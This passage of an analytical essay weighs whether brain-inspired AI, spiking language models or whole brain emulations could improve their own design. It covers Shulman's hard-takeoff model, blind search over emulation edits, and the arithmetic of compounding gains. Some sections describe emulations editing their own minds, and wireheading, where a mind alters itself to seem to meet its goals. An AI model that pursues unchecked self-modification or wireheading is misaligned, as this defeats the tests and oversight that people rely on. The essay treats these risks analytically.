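The premise most open to doubt is that useful mechanisms have understandable explanations. Byrnes is much less sure that this holds outside the cortex. He places instincts in the brainstem and hypothalamus, two older parts of the brain, and can imagine an instinct that helps in 500 situations and harms in 499, with no tidy explanation. This is a problem for his argument if the cortex can't learn well without such instincts. In the discussion of his essay, he says the cortex does need signals from other regions, for example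 to mark human speech as worth attention.

Byrnes doesn't think builders need to reproduce the full set of human social instincts. Engineers might instead direct what the system learns by choosing its training data and rewards, as they already do with ordinary AI. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for a cortex-like learner, because there is no complete description of one to test. Byrnes says it is a "gut feeling" that such knowledge will lead to AGI within a few decades.

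### Resemblance without the causes

In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008), Yudkowsky objects to inferring that a system will be intelligent because it resembles a brain. A computer chip adds numbers because its designers understood addition and arranged transistors to carry it out, and it would work equally well if nobody had ever seen an abacus. He asks anyone who expects intelligence from a neural network to explain how the network will produce it, without mentioning brains. A builder who has no explanation has no way to find the mistake if the network fails. Yudkowsky makes an exception for an emulation, meaning a network as similar to human brains as they are to each other.

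Several commenters thought Yudkowsky was attacking a view that no serious researcher held. He answered by naming a company that had raised millions of dollars for a project of this kind. A later reader wrote that the essay "has aged poorly", which is true of one sentence, where Yudkowsky wrote that expecting a neural network to think was like building a computer in the shape of a little person and expecting it to walk.

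The reasoning has held up better than the example. If you replace the connection strengths in any capable language model with random numbers, it keeps its size, parallel structure and resemblance to a brain, but it produces nonsense. Training, data and the arrangement of the network make the difference. A commenter on the sequel, *Failure By Analogy*, sensibly suggested using resemblance as a source of guesses to test. Neuron-like units turned out to be a very good guess, but only experiments could show that.

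Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, has nearly the opposite complaint, that model neurons are too unlike real ones. In a 2015 blog post, he compares a single neuron to a whole convolutional network, a type of AI that recognises images by scanning them for small patterns. He bases part of his case on dendritic spikes, which are local surges of voltage in a neuron's input branches. Three signals that arrive close together on one branch may set off a spike and make the cell fire, while the same signals on three separate branches may not. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron responds the same way in both cases because it adds up all its inputs at a single point.

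Proteins and genes inside a neuron also change how it responds, over minutes or days. Dettmers concludes that popular estimates of the brain's computing power are too low by many orders of magnitude, and that a technological singularity is unlikely this century. His own figures are rough. He gives the adult brain about 10 trillion synapses, or fewer than 120 per neuron, but also says that an average neuron in the cerebrum has 5,000 to 15,000.

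A more serious weakness is that his argument concerns what it takes to match a brain, which may be far more than it takes to build something intelligent. Byrnes suspects that if glial cells had never existed, evolution would have produced circuits that did the same work without them. Ordinary language models have units even simpler than the leaky neuron, with no voltage that builds up over time, yet they can write programs and solve mathematical problems. The complexity of real neurons is therefore a good reason to doubt that a brain-scale simulation reproduces a brain, but a weaker reason to doubt neuromorphic AI.

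Dettmers makes a stronger objection when he says that the activity in brain simulations doesn't represent anything and that the simulations have no memories. He would count a simulated visual system as progress towards AI if it did well on standard tests of image recognition.

### Starting structure, a body and experience

A child's brain also has advantages that a new simulation lacks: a starting structure shaped by evolution, a body, and years of learning from the world and other people. *Why Brains Beat AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that plasticity constantly changes the brain's architecture, while an AI's stays the same.

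The critic of Cannell's essay pointed out in the same discussion that image recognisers needed enormous collections of labelled pictures, and that translation programs trained on a million pairs of sentences still translated worse than people. People learn from far less data, which suggests that they start with better assumptions. Builders usually compensate by giving the machine more data. That costs more, but they pay only once because they can copy the trained system.

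A body seems to affect what a mind becomes good at more than whether it can learn. Cannell expects experience to shape a universal learner, so that one raised in a human-like body would develop a human-like mind. Language models learn mostly from text and can still do mathematics and programming, so at least those abilities don't require a body, though moving around a kitchen may.

Gaining experience is a bigger obstacle for detailed simulations, because most run too slowly to learn much in a practical amount of time. Builders of neuromorphic AI can choose simpler neurons and run them much faster than biological ones, but they must then work out how to train a network that communicates in spikes.

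### Why spikes are hard to train

Most artificial neural networks learn by gradient descent. A computer calculates how the network's error would change if each connection were slightly stronger, then adjusts every connection a little to reduce the error.

This doesn't work directly with spikes. Suppose a neuron fires at a voltage of 1 and its input brings it to 0.80. If a slightly stronger synapse raises the voltage to 0.81, the neuron still doesn't fire, so the error stays the same. The calculated slope is zero, and the computer leaves the synapse unchanged. At the threshold, the output jumps from 0 to 1 and has no usable slope.

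A surrogate gradient replaces the missing slope with an invented one. The neuron still either fires or doesn't, but when the computer works out the adjustments, it treats the output as if it rose smoothly. Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, use the slope of an arctangent curve, which in a common form is

slope = 1 / (1 + (π × (voltage − threshold))²)

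In the simplest case, a neuron has one synapse, its voltage equals the synapse's strength, and the neuron is being trained to fire. While it stays silent, the error is 1, and each round of training adds 0.1 times the slope to the synapse's strength.

| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the synapse | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| Does the neuron fire? | No | No | No | Yes |
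| True slope | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Surrogate slope | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.98 | Not needed |

With the true slope, the strength would have stayed at 0.80. Even with the surrogate slope, neurons far from firing hardly learn. If the strength had started at −2, for example, the surrogate slope would have been only 0.01. Small errors in the surrogate slopes can also add up in a network with many layers.

This training method adapts backpropagation to spikes. The resulting network signals somewhat like a brain, but its training is no more brain-like than ordinary deep learning.

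### Spiking language models

Language models are a good way to study general ability in spiking networks, because language tests cover many subjects and researchers can compare spiking models with ordinary ones of similar size.

Saunders and colleagues made the cleanest comparison. They trained three kinds of model on the same text with the same amounts of computing: a spiking network, the same design without spikes, and a transformer, the design behind most language models. The non-spiking version did slightly worse than the transformer, by about the same margin at every scale. Spikes added a further penalty, which shrank from 0.34 to 0.23 nats as the computing increased about 33-fold. (A nat is a unit of prediction error, and an extra 0.23 nats means the model is about 25% more uncertain about each piece of text.)

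Interpolating between their results shows that, at the largest scale they compared, the spiking network needed about four times as much computing as its non-spiking twin to predict equally well, and about 14 times as much as the transformer. If the penalty kept shrinking at the same rate, it would disappear after another thousandfold increase in computing. The team trained one larger spiking model, with 2.4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and it performed almost exactly as they had predicted. But they trained no non-spiking model of that size, so nobody knows whether the penalty kept shrinking.

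Zhao, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, an older language model, in which the timing of a single spike represents a number. It averaged 49.5% on tests of common sense and reading, against 51.6% for ordinary GPT-2. The gap was much wider, 39.4% against 51.2%, on a test that asks for the last word of a passage, where the answer depends on something much earlier in the text. Zhao and colleagues think small errors in spike timing build up over the passage.

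More capable spiking models start from an ordinary model that is already trained. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) began with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary transformer, and kept most of its parameters. They replaced most of its attention layers, which relate each word to earlier ones, with kinds that need less computation. The change initially ruined the model's predictions. After training on only 3 billion tokens, or pieces of text, the model recovered 96% of its original score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This fast recovery suggests that most of the knowledge came from Qwen. After 14 billion tokens of training in all, the new model averaged 66.3 on eight tests, against 69.6 for the basic version of Qwen3-4B. On the harder problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the best version of SpikingBrain2.0 scored 47%, while Qwen's reasoning version scored 77%.

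Those scores come from a version that doesn't use spikes. To make a spiking version, the team rounded the signals between units to whole numbers and wrote each in binary, with a spike for every 1. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so it becomes a spike worth 4, a silence and a spike worth 1. If the connection has a strength of 0.3, an ordinary chip calculates 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and the spiking version gets the same result by adding 0.3 × 4 and 0.3 × 1. The rounding lowered the average score on another set of tests by 0.7%, but the spikes had no further effect because they encode the same numbers.

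The first SpikingBrain models, released in 2025, were made by a similar conversion and have 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. The smaller one needed about 150 billion tokens of further training, and its successor beats it on most tests. *QuantaSpike* (2026) reports another method for converting existing models, which lowered Llama-3-8B's scores by 1.5 points on average and Qwen3-8B's by 2.2. Conversion worked less well in *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), where the smallest converted model produced the same characters as its original 88% of the time and the largest only 72%. The paper attributes this partly to surrogate gradients.

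| Model | Parameters | Origin | Ability compared with ordinary models | Evidence on energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Up to 2.4 billion | Trained from scratch | Needs about 4 times the computing of its non-spiking twin | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Trained from scratch | Close on common sense, much worse at predicting text | Estimate from spike counts |
| Pan and colleagues | 5 billion | Converted from Qwen3-4B | Slightly worse on most tests, much worse on hard mathematics | Simulation of a chip circuit |
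| *QuantaSpike* | 8 billion | Converted from Llama and Qwen | 1.5 to 2.2 points lower | Estimate from the cost of each operation |

Models described as "spiking" differ in how much of their computation uses spikes. According to *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026), several earlier models keep ordinary multiplications or other non-spiking steps. *SpikeDecoder* (2026) presents a GPT-style design that uses only spikes, but its results so far come from smaller tests.

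Every converted model here is slightly less capable than its original, and the models trained from scratch predict text less well than ordinary ones. Models that use spikes can evidently have a broad range of abilities, but nothing in these results suggests that the spikes produce those abilities.

### Efficiency is not generality

The main reason for using spikes is to save energy. A chip can skip the computation for a neuron that doesn't spike, and in SpikingBrain2.0 only about 36% of possible spikes occur. Pan and colleagues simulated a circuit that takes advantage of this, and it used 47% less power than a conventional circuit for the same kind of calculation. But power is energy per second, and the comparison doesn't include how long each circuit takes. The spiking circuit receives binary digits one after another, which could make it slower. If it takes more than about 1.9 times as long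 as the conventional circuit, it uses more energy.

The advertised tenfold speed-up is in the time the model takes to start producing output after processing 4 million tokens on ordinary graphics processors. It comes from attention layers that need less computation, not from spikes.

None of these teams measured a language model running on a neuromorphic chip. Zhao and colleagues warn that their estimate omits the energy used to move data, which can exceed all the rest. *The Sparsity Ceiling* (2026), a study of when spiking saves energy, also relies on estimates and calls for measurements on real chips. Such measurements exist for ordinary models. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 of them and found that a typical set-up used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as another that scored at least as well. Switching to a different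 ordinary model may therefore be enough to halve energy use.

The largest neuromorphic machines have mostly been used for research. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024 with 1.15 billion artificial neurons, went to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States for scientific computing. In 2025 Zhejiang University in China presented Darwin Monkey, which has about 2 billion artificial neurons. Its builders used it for early simulations of animal brains and to run a version of the Chinese language model DeepSeek. When it ran DeepSeek, its abilities came from the software, as they would on any other computer. In 2020, Byrnes had the impression that most people in the field were working on low-power sensors.

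Cheaper computing could still lead to more capable AI, since a developer could afford larger models or more copies. So far, the savings expected from spikes apply to running a model, not to training it. Zhao and colleagues trained their model on ordinary graphics processors, where they say spiking networks often use more energy than conventional ones. Robots with human-level intelligence and brain-sized computers may eventually need neuromorphic chips, as a commenter on Byrnes's essay argued, but such robots could come long after the first AGI. Byrnes replied that AGI could be practical without the brain's efficiency. By his estimate, a computer could use 10,000 times as much energy as a brain before its electricity cost as much as a minimum-wage worker. A brain uses about 20 watts, so the computer would use 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

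By "brain-inspired AGI," Byrnes means AI that uses the brain's algorithms, not AI that uses its spikes. He thinks spikes may even be a poor fit for the algorithms of human intelligence, and that evolution used them because nothing else was available. Nearly all the evidence from spiking language models concerns the use of spikes. The models learn by backpropagation, mostly from predicting text, and their architectures come from ordinary AI. Pan and colleagues compare their selective attention layers to the way the brain filters memories, but they chose where to put those layers by testing which arrangement preserved the most of Qwen's ability, and the comparison isn't needed to explain why the model works.

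Evidence about the algorithms is scarcer and less direct. Cannell notes that artificial networks trained on images develop feature detectors like those in the visual cortex, and he takes this as support for a single learning method. But he also reports that many different learning algorithms produce the same features from suitable data, so the resemblance doesn't show that the brain uses any particular one of them. A better test would be to program a proposed cortical algorithm, with or without spikes, and see whether it masters unfamiliar tasks from as little experience as a person needs.

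## Whether a brain-based system could improve its own design

A brain-based system as capable as a person, whether it emulates a particular brain or runs an algorithm taken from the cortex, would pass the test of general competence. That wouldn't show that it could improve its own design, because people are generally competent too and can't redesign their own brains. An online commenter joked that a woman conceived by artificial insemination is technically a strong AI, meaning an artificial mind of human ability, yet she can't look at her neurons and work out what they do or how to fix them.

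She fails two of the five tests, self-knowledge and access to her own design. An emulation of her brain could pass the access test immediately, because its brain would be a file that a program can change. But it would still know no more about its neurons than she does. The main disagreement is whether access can make up for the missing knowledge.

### The advantages of being software

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys how a digital mind could outperform a biological one. Such a mind could move to faster hardware and copy itself as easily as people copy files. With access to its source code, it could also change how it thinks.

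Copying an emulation is useful even if nobody changes the mind. Operators could save its state at regular intervals, find the moment when it worked best, and start a copy from that moment for every short task. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. It would probably be a one-time gain, since no copy would be better than the original at its best.

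A neuroscientist cannot return a living brain to an earlier state, but an emulated neuroscientist could rerun a minute of its own activity with one synapse changed. If the program used the same random numbers in both runs, any difference would come from that synapse. A contributor to the online discussion *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* adds that engineers could make any simulated neuron fire on command. They could also set the number of receptors on its surface, in patterns that no living brain produces.

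None of this gives the emulation control over its own file. The same contributor distinguishes emulations that an employer or outside experimenter controls from those that can adjust themselves, perhaps by turning a knob for an emotion. An emulated programmer without permission to change the program that runs it would fail the access test, as a living programmer does.

Shulman's and Sotala's proposals can be arranged as a path from shallow changes to deep ones:

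1. Run the same mind faster or more cheaply by improving the program that simulates its neurons.
2. Start each copy from the best saved state.
3. Teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, and use the best as the starting point for the next generation.
4. Alter the simulated neurons to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or different genes, and keep the alterations that help.
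5. Redesign parts of the mind, for example by adding the sense for code that Yudkowsky proposed, or a specialised module for designing other modules.

The first three steps don't change the mind's design. The third is ordinary learning, made more efficient by copying the best students. The fourth is the first that could change the learning rule. Unlike the fifth, it doesn't require a theory of how the brain works, as long as the experimenters can tell good results from bad.

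Shulman expected most alterations at the fourth step to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. The method also relies on deleting failed emulations to free their hardware. If emulations are people, many would suffer for each improvement, and an emulated researcher might refuse to take part. Shulman answered that some groups of copies might accept deletion for a shared aim.

### How long an emulated day takes

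Every step on this path requires the emulation to spend time working or learning, and how long that takes depends on the simulation's speed. An eight-hour working day takes about 33 days if the simulation runs 100 times slower than real time, and 4.8 minutes if it runs 100 times faster.

| Speed compared with life | Example | Time for an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 times slower | K computer network, 2013 | 2.2 years |
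| 120 times slower | Digital Brain, 2024 | 40 days |
| 100 times slower | IBM's cat-scale model, 2009 | 33 days |
| The same | A living person | 8 hours |
| 5 times faster | Estimated limit for a detailed human emulation | 96 minutes |
| 100 times faster | None yet | 4.8 minutes |

The fivefold limit comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo. It assumes a program that updates every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, with all processors finishing one update before any starts the next. At five times biological speed, each update has to finish within 20 microseconds. Calculating the neurons' new states takes about 11 microseconds, leaving about 9 for exchanging spikes between processors. At ten times biological speed, each update would have to finish within 10 microseconds, which is too short for the calculation alone.

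By the same estimate, one emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 processors, or their equivalent, and cost about $40,000 an hour. More processors would speed up the calculation at a higher price. But at 100 times the speed of a biological brain, each update would have to finish in one microsecond, about the time a message takes to travel from one processor to another and back.

These limits apply to detailed neuron models on current types of processor, and neuromorphic AI with simpler neurons could run much faster. The limits still cast doubt on the speeds that early writers on emulation assumed. Salamon, presenting joint work with Shulman in the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, imagined emulations running 100 or 1,000 times faster than people, which would give a country with a four-year lead over its rivals up to 4,000 years of thinking time. At five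 times human speed, the same lead would give it 20 years.

### Shulman's takeoff argument

Carl Shulman argued in 2008 that emulations could cause explosive progress with little more than the first step on the path. His essay *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* was a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who expected emulations to transform the economy without putting one project far ahead of the rest.

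The argument starts with a project in which a few thousand engineers have built a working brain emulation and keep finding ways to make it cheaper to run. Once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a living one costs to hire, the project can scan its best engineers, let them study at high speed, and copy them. From then on, computing hardware, rather than the supply of experts, limits progress. Each improvement to the software lets the same hardware run more emulated engineers, who find further improvements.

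Shulman described this with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving the software. The hardware, h, stays fixed in the short run. The efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on s. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

The outcome depends on how quickly research raises efficiency. Suppose the project has already taken 10,000 researcher-years, and its hardware can initially run 10,000 emulated researchers.

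| Effect of research on efficiency | Months for the total research to double | Months for the second doubling | Months for the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Four times the research doubles efficiency | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Twice the research doubles efficiency | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Twice the research quadruples efficiency | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

Shulman thought that this process would become very slow with too little hardware, and that ten times as much could make it explode. The equation supports a weaker conclusion. Because h multiplies the whole rate, ten times the hardware divides every number in the table by ten but leaves the pattern in each row unchanged. If the gains are diminishing, more hardware brings the project to the hard problems sooner. Even then, decades of research might take a few years, which could feel like an explosion to people outside the project.

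The equation also treats researcher-years as interchangeable, so a million researchers would accomplish as much in a minute as two researchers do in a year. Sotala discusses a similar limit in computing, Amdahl's law. Extra processors can't shorten the part of a calculation that has to happen in sequence. If a tenth of a research project has to happen in sequence, adding more copies can't speed it up more than tenfold. Running the copies faster could speed it up further, unless they had to wait for a physical experiment.

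The scenario Shulman starts from may also be further away than he supposed. He imagined a government running many millions of emulations on its country's server farms. By the 2026 memo's estimate, all the world's AI hardware at the end of that year equals about 40 million H100s, enough to run 2,000 emulations. An hour of an emulation's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Costs would have to fall by a factor of 40 to 200 before emulated engineers became cheaper than human ones.

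Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make a brain emulation a thousand times cheaper without understanding how it worked. He argued that anyone who could do it without driving the emulation insane could also make it more intelligent. Hanson expected early savings at least that large, from engineers cutting corners and checking that the emulation stayed sane.

Some savings don't require that kind of understanding. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so a program can update a synapse only when a spike arrives. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that this makes a simulation 10 to 50 times more efficient, but the figure of $40,000 an hour already includes the saving. Cutting the cost further would require methods such as removing synapses or training a smaller network to imitate the emulation. Nobody knows how much of a person's ability would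 survive these methods, so Yudkowsky's objection is stronger for them.

If the emulated engineers achieved the savings, they would pass part of the access test, because they would be rewriting the program that runs them. There would then be more of them, but their minds would be unchanged. To become better engineers, they would need the later steps on the path.

### Why an evolved brain is hard to understand

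An emulation's file might be easy to edit but almost impossible to understand. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes compares two ways of making an emulation. The first is to measure every neuron and connection without learning what any of them is for, which would produce a gigantic list of numbered neurons and the coded types of synapse that connect them. The second is to work out the brain's algorithms before filling in a particular person's details. Byrnes writes that this version would look more like an ordinary machine-learning program, with parts labelled "value function" or "prediction error vector". The person's memories and skills would still be enormous tables of numbers that nobody could interpret.

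Byrnes expects that random changes to the first kind of file would mostly break it, so he would welcome such an emulation. People could put it to work but couldn't turn it into something more dangerous. With the second kind, someone might try giving the cortex ten times as many neurons, or replacing every human drive with a desire to raise a company's share price.

But Byrnes doubts that anyone can build the first kind. One of his examples is a group of neurons that release the hormone oxytocin in pulses while a mother nurses. Researchers knew exactly what they were trying to explain, but still needed decades to build a model in which the pulses arose from the properties of individual cells. Anyone emulating a brain would face thousands of such problems, often without knowing what the cells were supposed to do. If Byrnes is right, the builders of any working emulation will understand a good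 deal about how it works, which weakens the objection that its brain is unreadable.

Brains are hard to read partly because of how they evolved. According to LessWrong's page on seed AI, they arose before deliberate thought existed, and evolution doesn't reorganise existing structures. Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code, which uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. One of the spare words could in principle come to specify a new amino acid, but every gene that already contained it would then produce a faulty protein unless all those genes changed at once. A programmer can make thousands of coordinated changes, whereas evolution proceeds through small changes that must each work on their own.

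Salamon compares the result to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that changing one part causes trouble in another. People can also observe very little of this tangle through introspection. For example, they can't watch a memory form or see how practice strengthens a skill.

Commenters on Byrnes's essay disagreed about whether random changes would usually break an emulation. The medical evidence in the 2026 memo suggests that it depends on what changes. Patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, so the brain's moment-to-moment activity seems to tolerate damage. Learning and mood are more delicate. Sedatives called benzodiazepines make it harder to form memories, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation would therefore have some settings with broad effects on its mind, and changing them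 could help improve it but could also easily ruin it.

Another commenter wondered whether the "Algernon argument", named after a fictional mouse whose enhanced intelligence doesn't last, applied to emulations. The argument is that evolution would already have made any simple change that increased intelligence, unless the change had some drawback. This is a good reason to expect few improvements from small random edits, but it is less convincing for changes whose drawback doesn't matter for an emulation. A larger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, but an emulation with a larger cortex would only need more hardware.

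The difficulty might also apply to minds in general. One commenter had once speculated that as minds become more complex, their complexity might outgrow their ability to understand it, so that no mind could understand itself well enough to improve. Mathematical counterexamples to similar claims later made this seem less likely. A mind could also study and improve one part of itself at a time, without understanding the whole at once.

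### How many trials a blind search would need

Salamon replies to the problem of spaghetti code that "if evolution can try variations, so can we". Evolution improved brains without any understanding of how they work, and emulated researchers could do the same as long as they could measure the results. How much they could improve brains this way would depend on the number of trials.

Suppose an emulation has 100 settings that affect its whole brain, such as how quickly each type of synapse strengthens. Researchers can raise or lower each setting by 10%, which gives 200 possible edits. They want to find any edit that makes the emulation 1% better at research.

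They compare an edited copy with an unedited one, starting both from the same saved state and giving them the same work. On any one day, the two might differ by about 3% through luck. Averaging over 100 days reduces that difference to about 3 ÷ √100, or 0.3%, which is small enough to detect a true gain of 1%. Testing each edit therefore takes 100 working days, and the full search takes 20,000.

Some improvements may require changing two or three settings together. There are 19,800 ways to change two settings and about 1.29 million ways to change three. The table is for 20 edited copies running around the clock, which would occupy about 1% of the AI hardware forecast in the memo for the end of 2026. It leaves out the unedited copies, whose results the researchers can reuse.

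| Search | Edits to test | 100 times slower than life | 5 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One setting at a time | 200 | 91 years | 67 days | 3 days |
| Every pair | 19,800 | 9,000 years | 18 years | 11 months |
| Every group of three | 1.29 million | 590,000 years | 1,200 years | 59 years |

At five times biological speed and $40,000 an hour, the first search would cost about $1.3 billion, which a government or a large company could afford. On these assumptions, blind search is a realistic way to tune a brain's existing settings, but it would be hopeless for inventing a new arrangement of parts, because dozens of changes might have to occur together before any of them helped.

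These figures depend on invented assumptions, and the true numbers could be much better or worse. If nine edits in ten caused obvious harm on the first day, stopping those trials early would cut the first search from 20,000 working days to 2,200. But some effects take a long time to appear. Byrnes describes neurons that help an animal avoid a food that made it ill. They respond to tastes from several hours earlier, through chemical changes that last up to eight hours, so a test lasting a few minutes would miss the effect. A test of 100 days would catch it but might miss a mental illness that took years to develop.

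The researchers also need a good measure of performance. Counting finished tasks is easy, but an edit that makes a copy work faster may also make it careless or less original. If the aim is to build a better AI researcher, the test has to score AI research, and it may take months to find out whether an idea is useful. Blind search does need only measurement, but good measurement may be nearly as hard to achieve as understanding how the system works.

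The search would be much shorter if the researchers knew enough to pick out the 100 most promising pairs of settings. They could test those in 33 days at five times biological speed, instead of spending 18 years on all of them. Their experiments would give them some of that knowledge. After 200 careful trials, an emulated neuroscientist might be able to predict what a new edit would do, which is what the self-knowledge test requires. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* predicts that experiments of this kind would be so cheap that they would quickly reveal how the brain's structure produces its abilities.

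It is doubtful that an emulated scientist could improve its own design quickly. The experiments would require few resources only if emulations did, and according to the 2026 memo, the effects of such changes would probably be very hard to interpret. Developers can copy and pause ordinary neural networks and read or change any number inside them, yet after years of work they can explain only part of what the networks do. An emulated scientist would start with the same kind of access to its own network, which would be messier than theirs.

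### Edited emulations

Enough editing must turn an emulation into neuromorphic AI, though nobody has defined the point at which this happens. An emulation's friends might still recognise it if its boredom were removed, but changing how it learns could make it a different person within a year. Salamon warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast".

*Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* predicts that true emulations would hardly last any time. They would be so easy to improve that their employers, or the emulations themselves, would soon turn them into neuromorphic AI. But much of the evidence it offers is that engineers could set any part of the simulated brain as they pleased. This shows that engineers could change the brain, but not that they would know which settings to choose.

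If each version of a brain-based system designs a better successor, the process counts as self-improvement even if the last version has nothing human left in it. The original person's sanity, skills and values are good evidence about a faithful copy, but they become weaker evidence with each edit, so every new version needs fresh tests of its competence.

Editing could also damage an emulation's wish to improve itself. Sotala gives the example of an emulation that relieves its grief by making itself believe that its dead friends are alive. This is a form of wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. Afterwards it may not want to undo the change. One safeguard would be a formal proof that an edit doesn't change the mind's goals, but that requires a precise account of what the edited parts do, which a list of neurons doesn't provide.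 It would be safer to have unedited copies test the edited one and decide whether to keep the change.

### Teams of emulated scientists

The five tests separate the work of a model's staff from the work of the model. But if unedited copies of an emulation do the testing and editing, the staff are copies of the model, so their work seems to count as self-improvement even though no single emulation edits itself.

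Suppose 99 copies of an emulated neuroscientist study and edit a 100th. The edited copy turns out to be better at research, so the others adopt the same edit. The group has used its original design to find a better one, which it now runs on. It makes sense to treat the group as the system and say that it improved itself, even though no copy operated on its own brain.

The verdict changes if the 99 emulations stay as they are and send the edited copy to do other work. The improver then stays constant, as in Yudkowsky's weak self-improvement, however good the edited copies become. The verdict also changes if living engineers choose the edits and the emulations only carry them out. Withdrawing the living staff for one round would show whether the emulations can produce the next improvement on their own.

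Emulated scientists might also write a new AI from scratch instead of modifying their own brains. Salamon considers this one reason a world with emulations would soon change, because if living researchers can design an AGI, emulated researchers can do it sooner. Unless they could also edit themselves, they would be AI researchers rather than seed AI. They might still prefer this route because the brain has no documentation, while they could document a new program as they wrote it.

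## Measuring whether improvements compound

A group of emulated scientists who found a useful edit to their own brains and kept it could pass four of the five tests. To pass the last one, compounding gains, they would need the edit to help them find further edits. A single gain can't show this, however large, so evaluators have to follow the system through several rounds of edits.

### The arithmetic of repeated gains

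The return on improvement, r, is the size of one round's gain divided by the size of the gain before it. If the first round adds g points to some measure of ability and r stays constant, the total gain after n rounds is

total = g × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

or simply g × n if r is exactly 1. The table shows the totals when the first round adds 10 points.

| r | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
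|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 20 | 20 | Approaches 20 |
| 0.8 | 34 | 45 | 49 | Approaches 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 74 | 260 | 1,867 | No limit |

If each gain is r times the one before, and r is below 1, the total can never exceed g / (1 − r), where g is the first gain. Yampolskiy imagines a self-optimising compiler that gains 20% and then 3%, so its r is 0.15. If that ratio held, its gains would add up to about 24%.

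Small differences in r have large effects after many rounds. After three rounds, a system with an r of 0.9 has gained 27 points and one with an r of 1.1 has gained 33, a difference that an ordinary test could miss. After 20 rounds, the totals are 88 and 573.

A high r may also fall later. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives the example of world population, which grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century. A 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026, but the United Nations projection Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

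The formula leaves out how long each round takes. Suppose r is 1.2, the first round gains 10 points in a month, and each round takes 1.5 times as long as the one before. The gains grow every round, but ten rounds take more than nine years, and progress slows from 10 points a month to 1.3.

The choice of scale can also change r. If an agent starts by solving 20% of the problems in a test and halves its failures in every round, its score rises to 60%, 80%, 90% and 95%. Its gains are 40, 20, 10 and 5 points, so r is 0.5, even though the agent removes the same share of its failures each time.

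OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. On OpenAI's main test data, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. OpenAI associates the latest drop, though numerically small, with major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. An r calculated from prediction errors could therefore differ greatly from one calculated from the number of problems a model solves.

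### What raises or lowers r

Between one round and the next, the improver may get better, and the remaining improvements may get harder to find. If the improver becomes a times as productive, and an improvement of the same size takes d times as much work, then

r = a / d

Bostrom uses a similar formula, in which the growth rate of intelligence equals "optimization power" (the design effort applied to improving it) divided by "recalcitrance" (the effort each further gain requires).

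Suppose each round makes a system 20% better at research, while the next improvement takes 50% more work. Then r is 1.2 / 1.5, or 0.8, and the total approaches 50 points. If the improver had stayed the same, r would have been 0.67 and the total would have approached 30. The gains shrink in both cases, even though the improver gets better in the first. Conversely, in weak self-improvement, a fixed improver can have an r above 1 if each discovery makes the next one easier. A curve of results alone therefore doesn't show whether the improver has changed.

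Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. This raises d, and replacing human researchers with machines does not stop the rise, because the problems themselves get harder.

Computing power limits a, since AI researchers need it for experiments and for running the AI itself. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how computing power affects the "time horizon", a measure developed by the non-profit research group METR. The time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Both the time horizon and computing power grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and the model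 implies that slower growth in computing power would slow the time horizon's growth in proportion. But the model assumes there is no runaway process driven by software alone, so its forecasts are not evidence against one.

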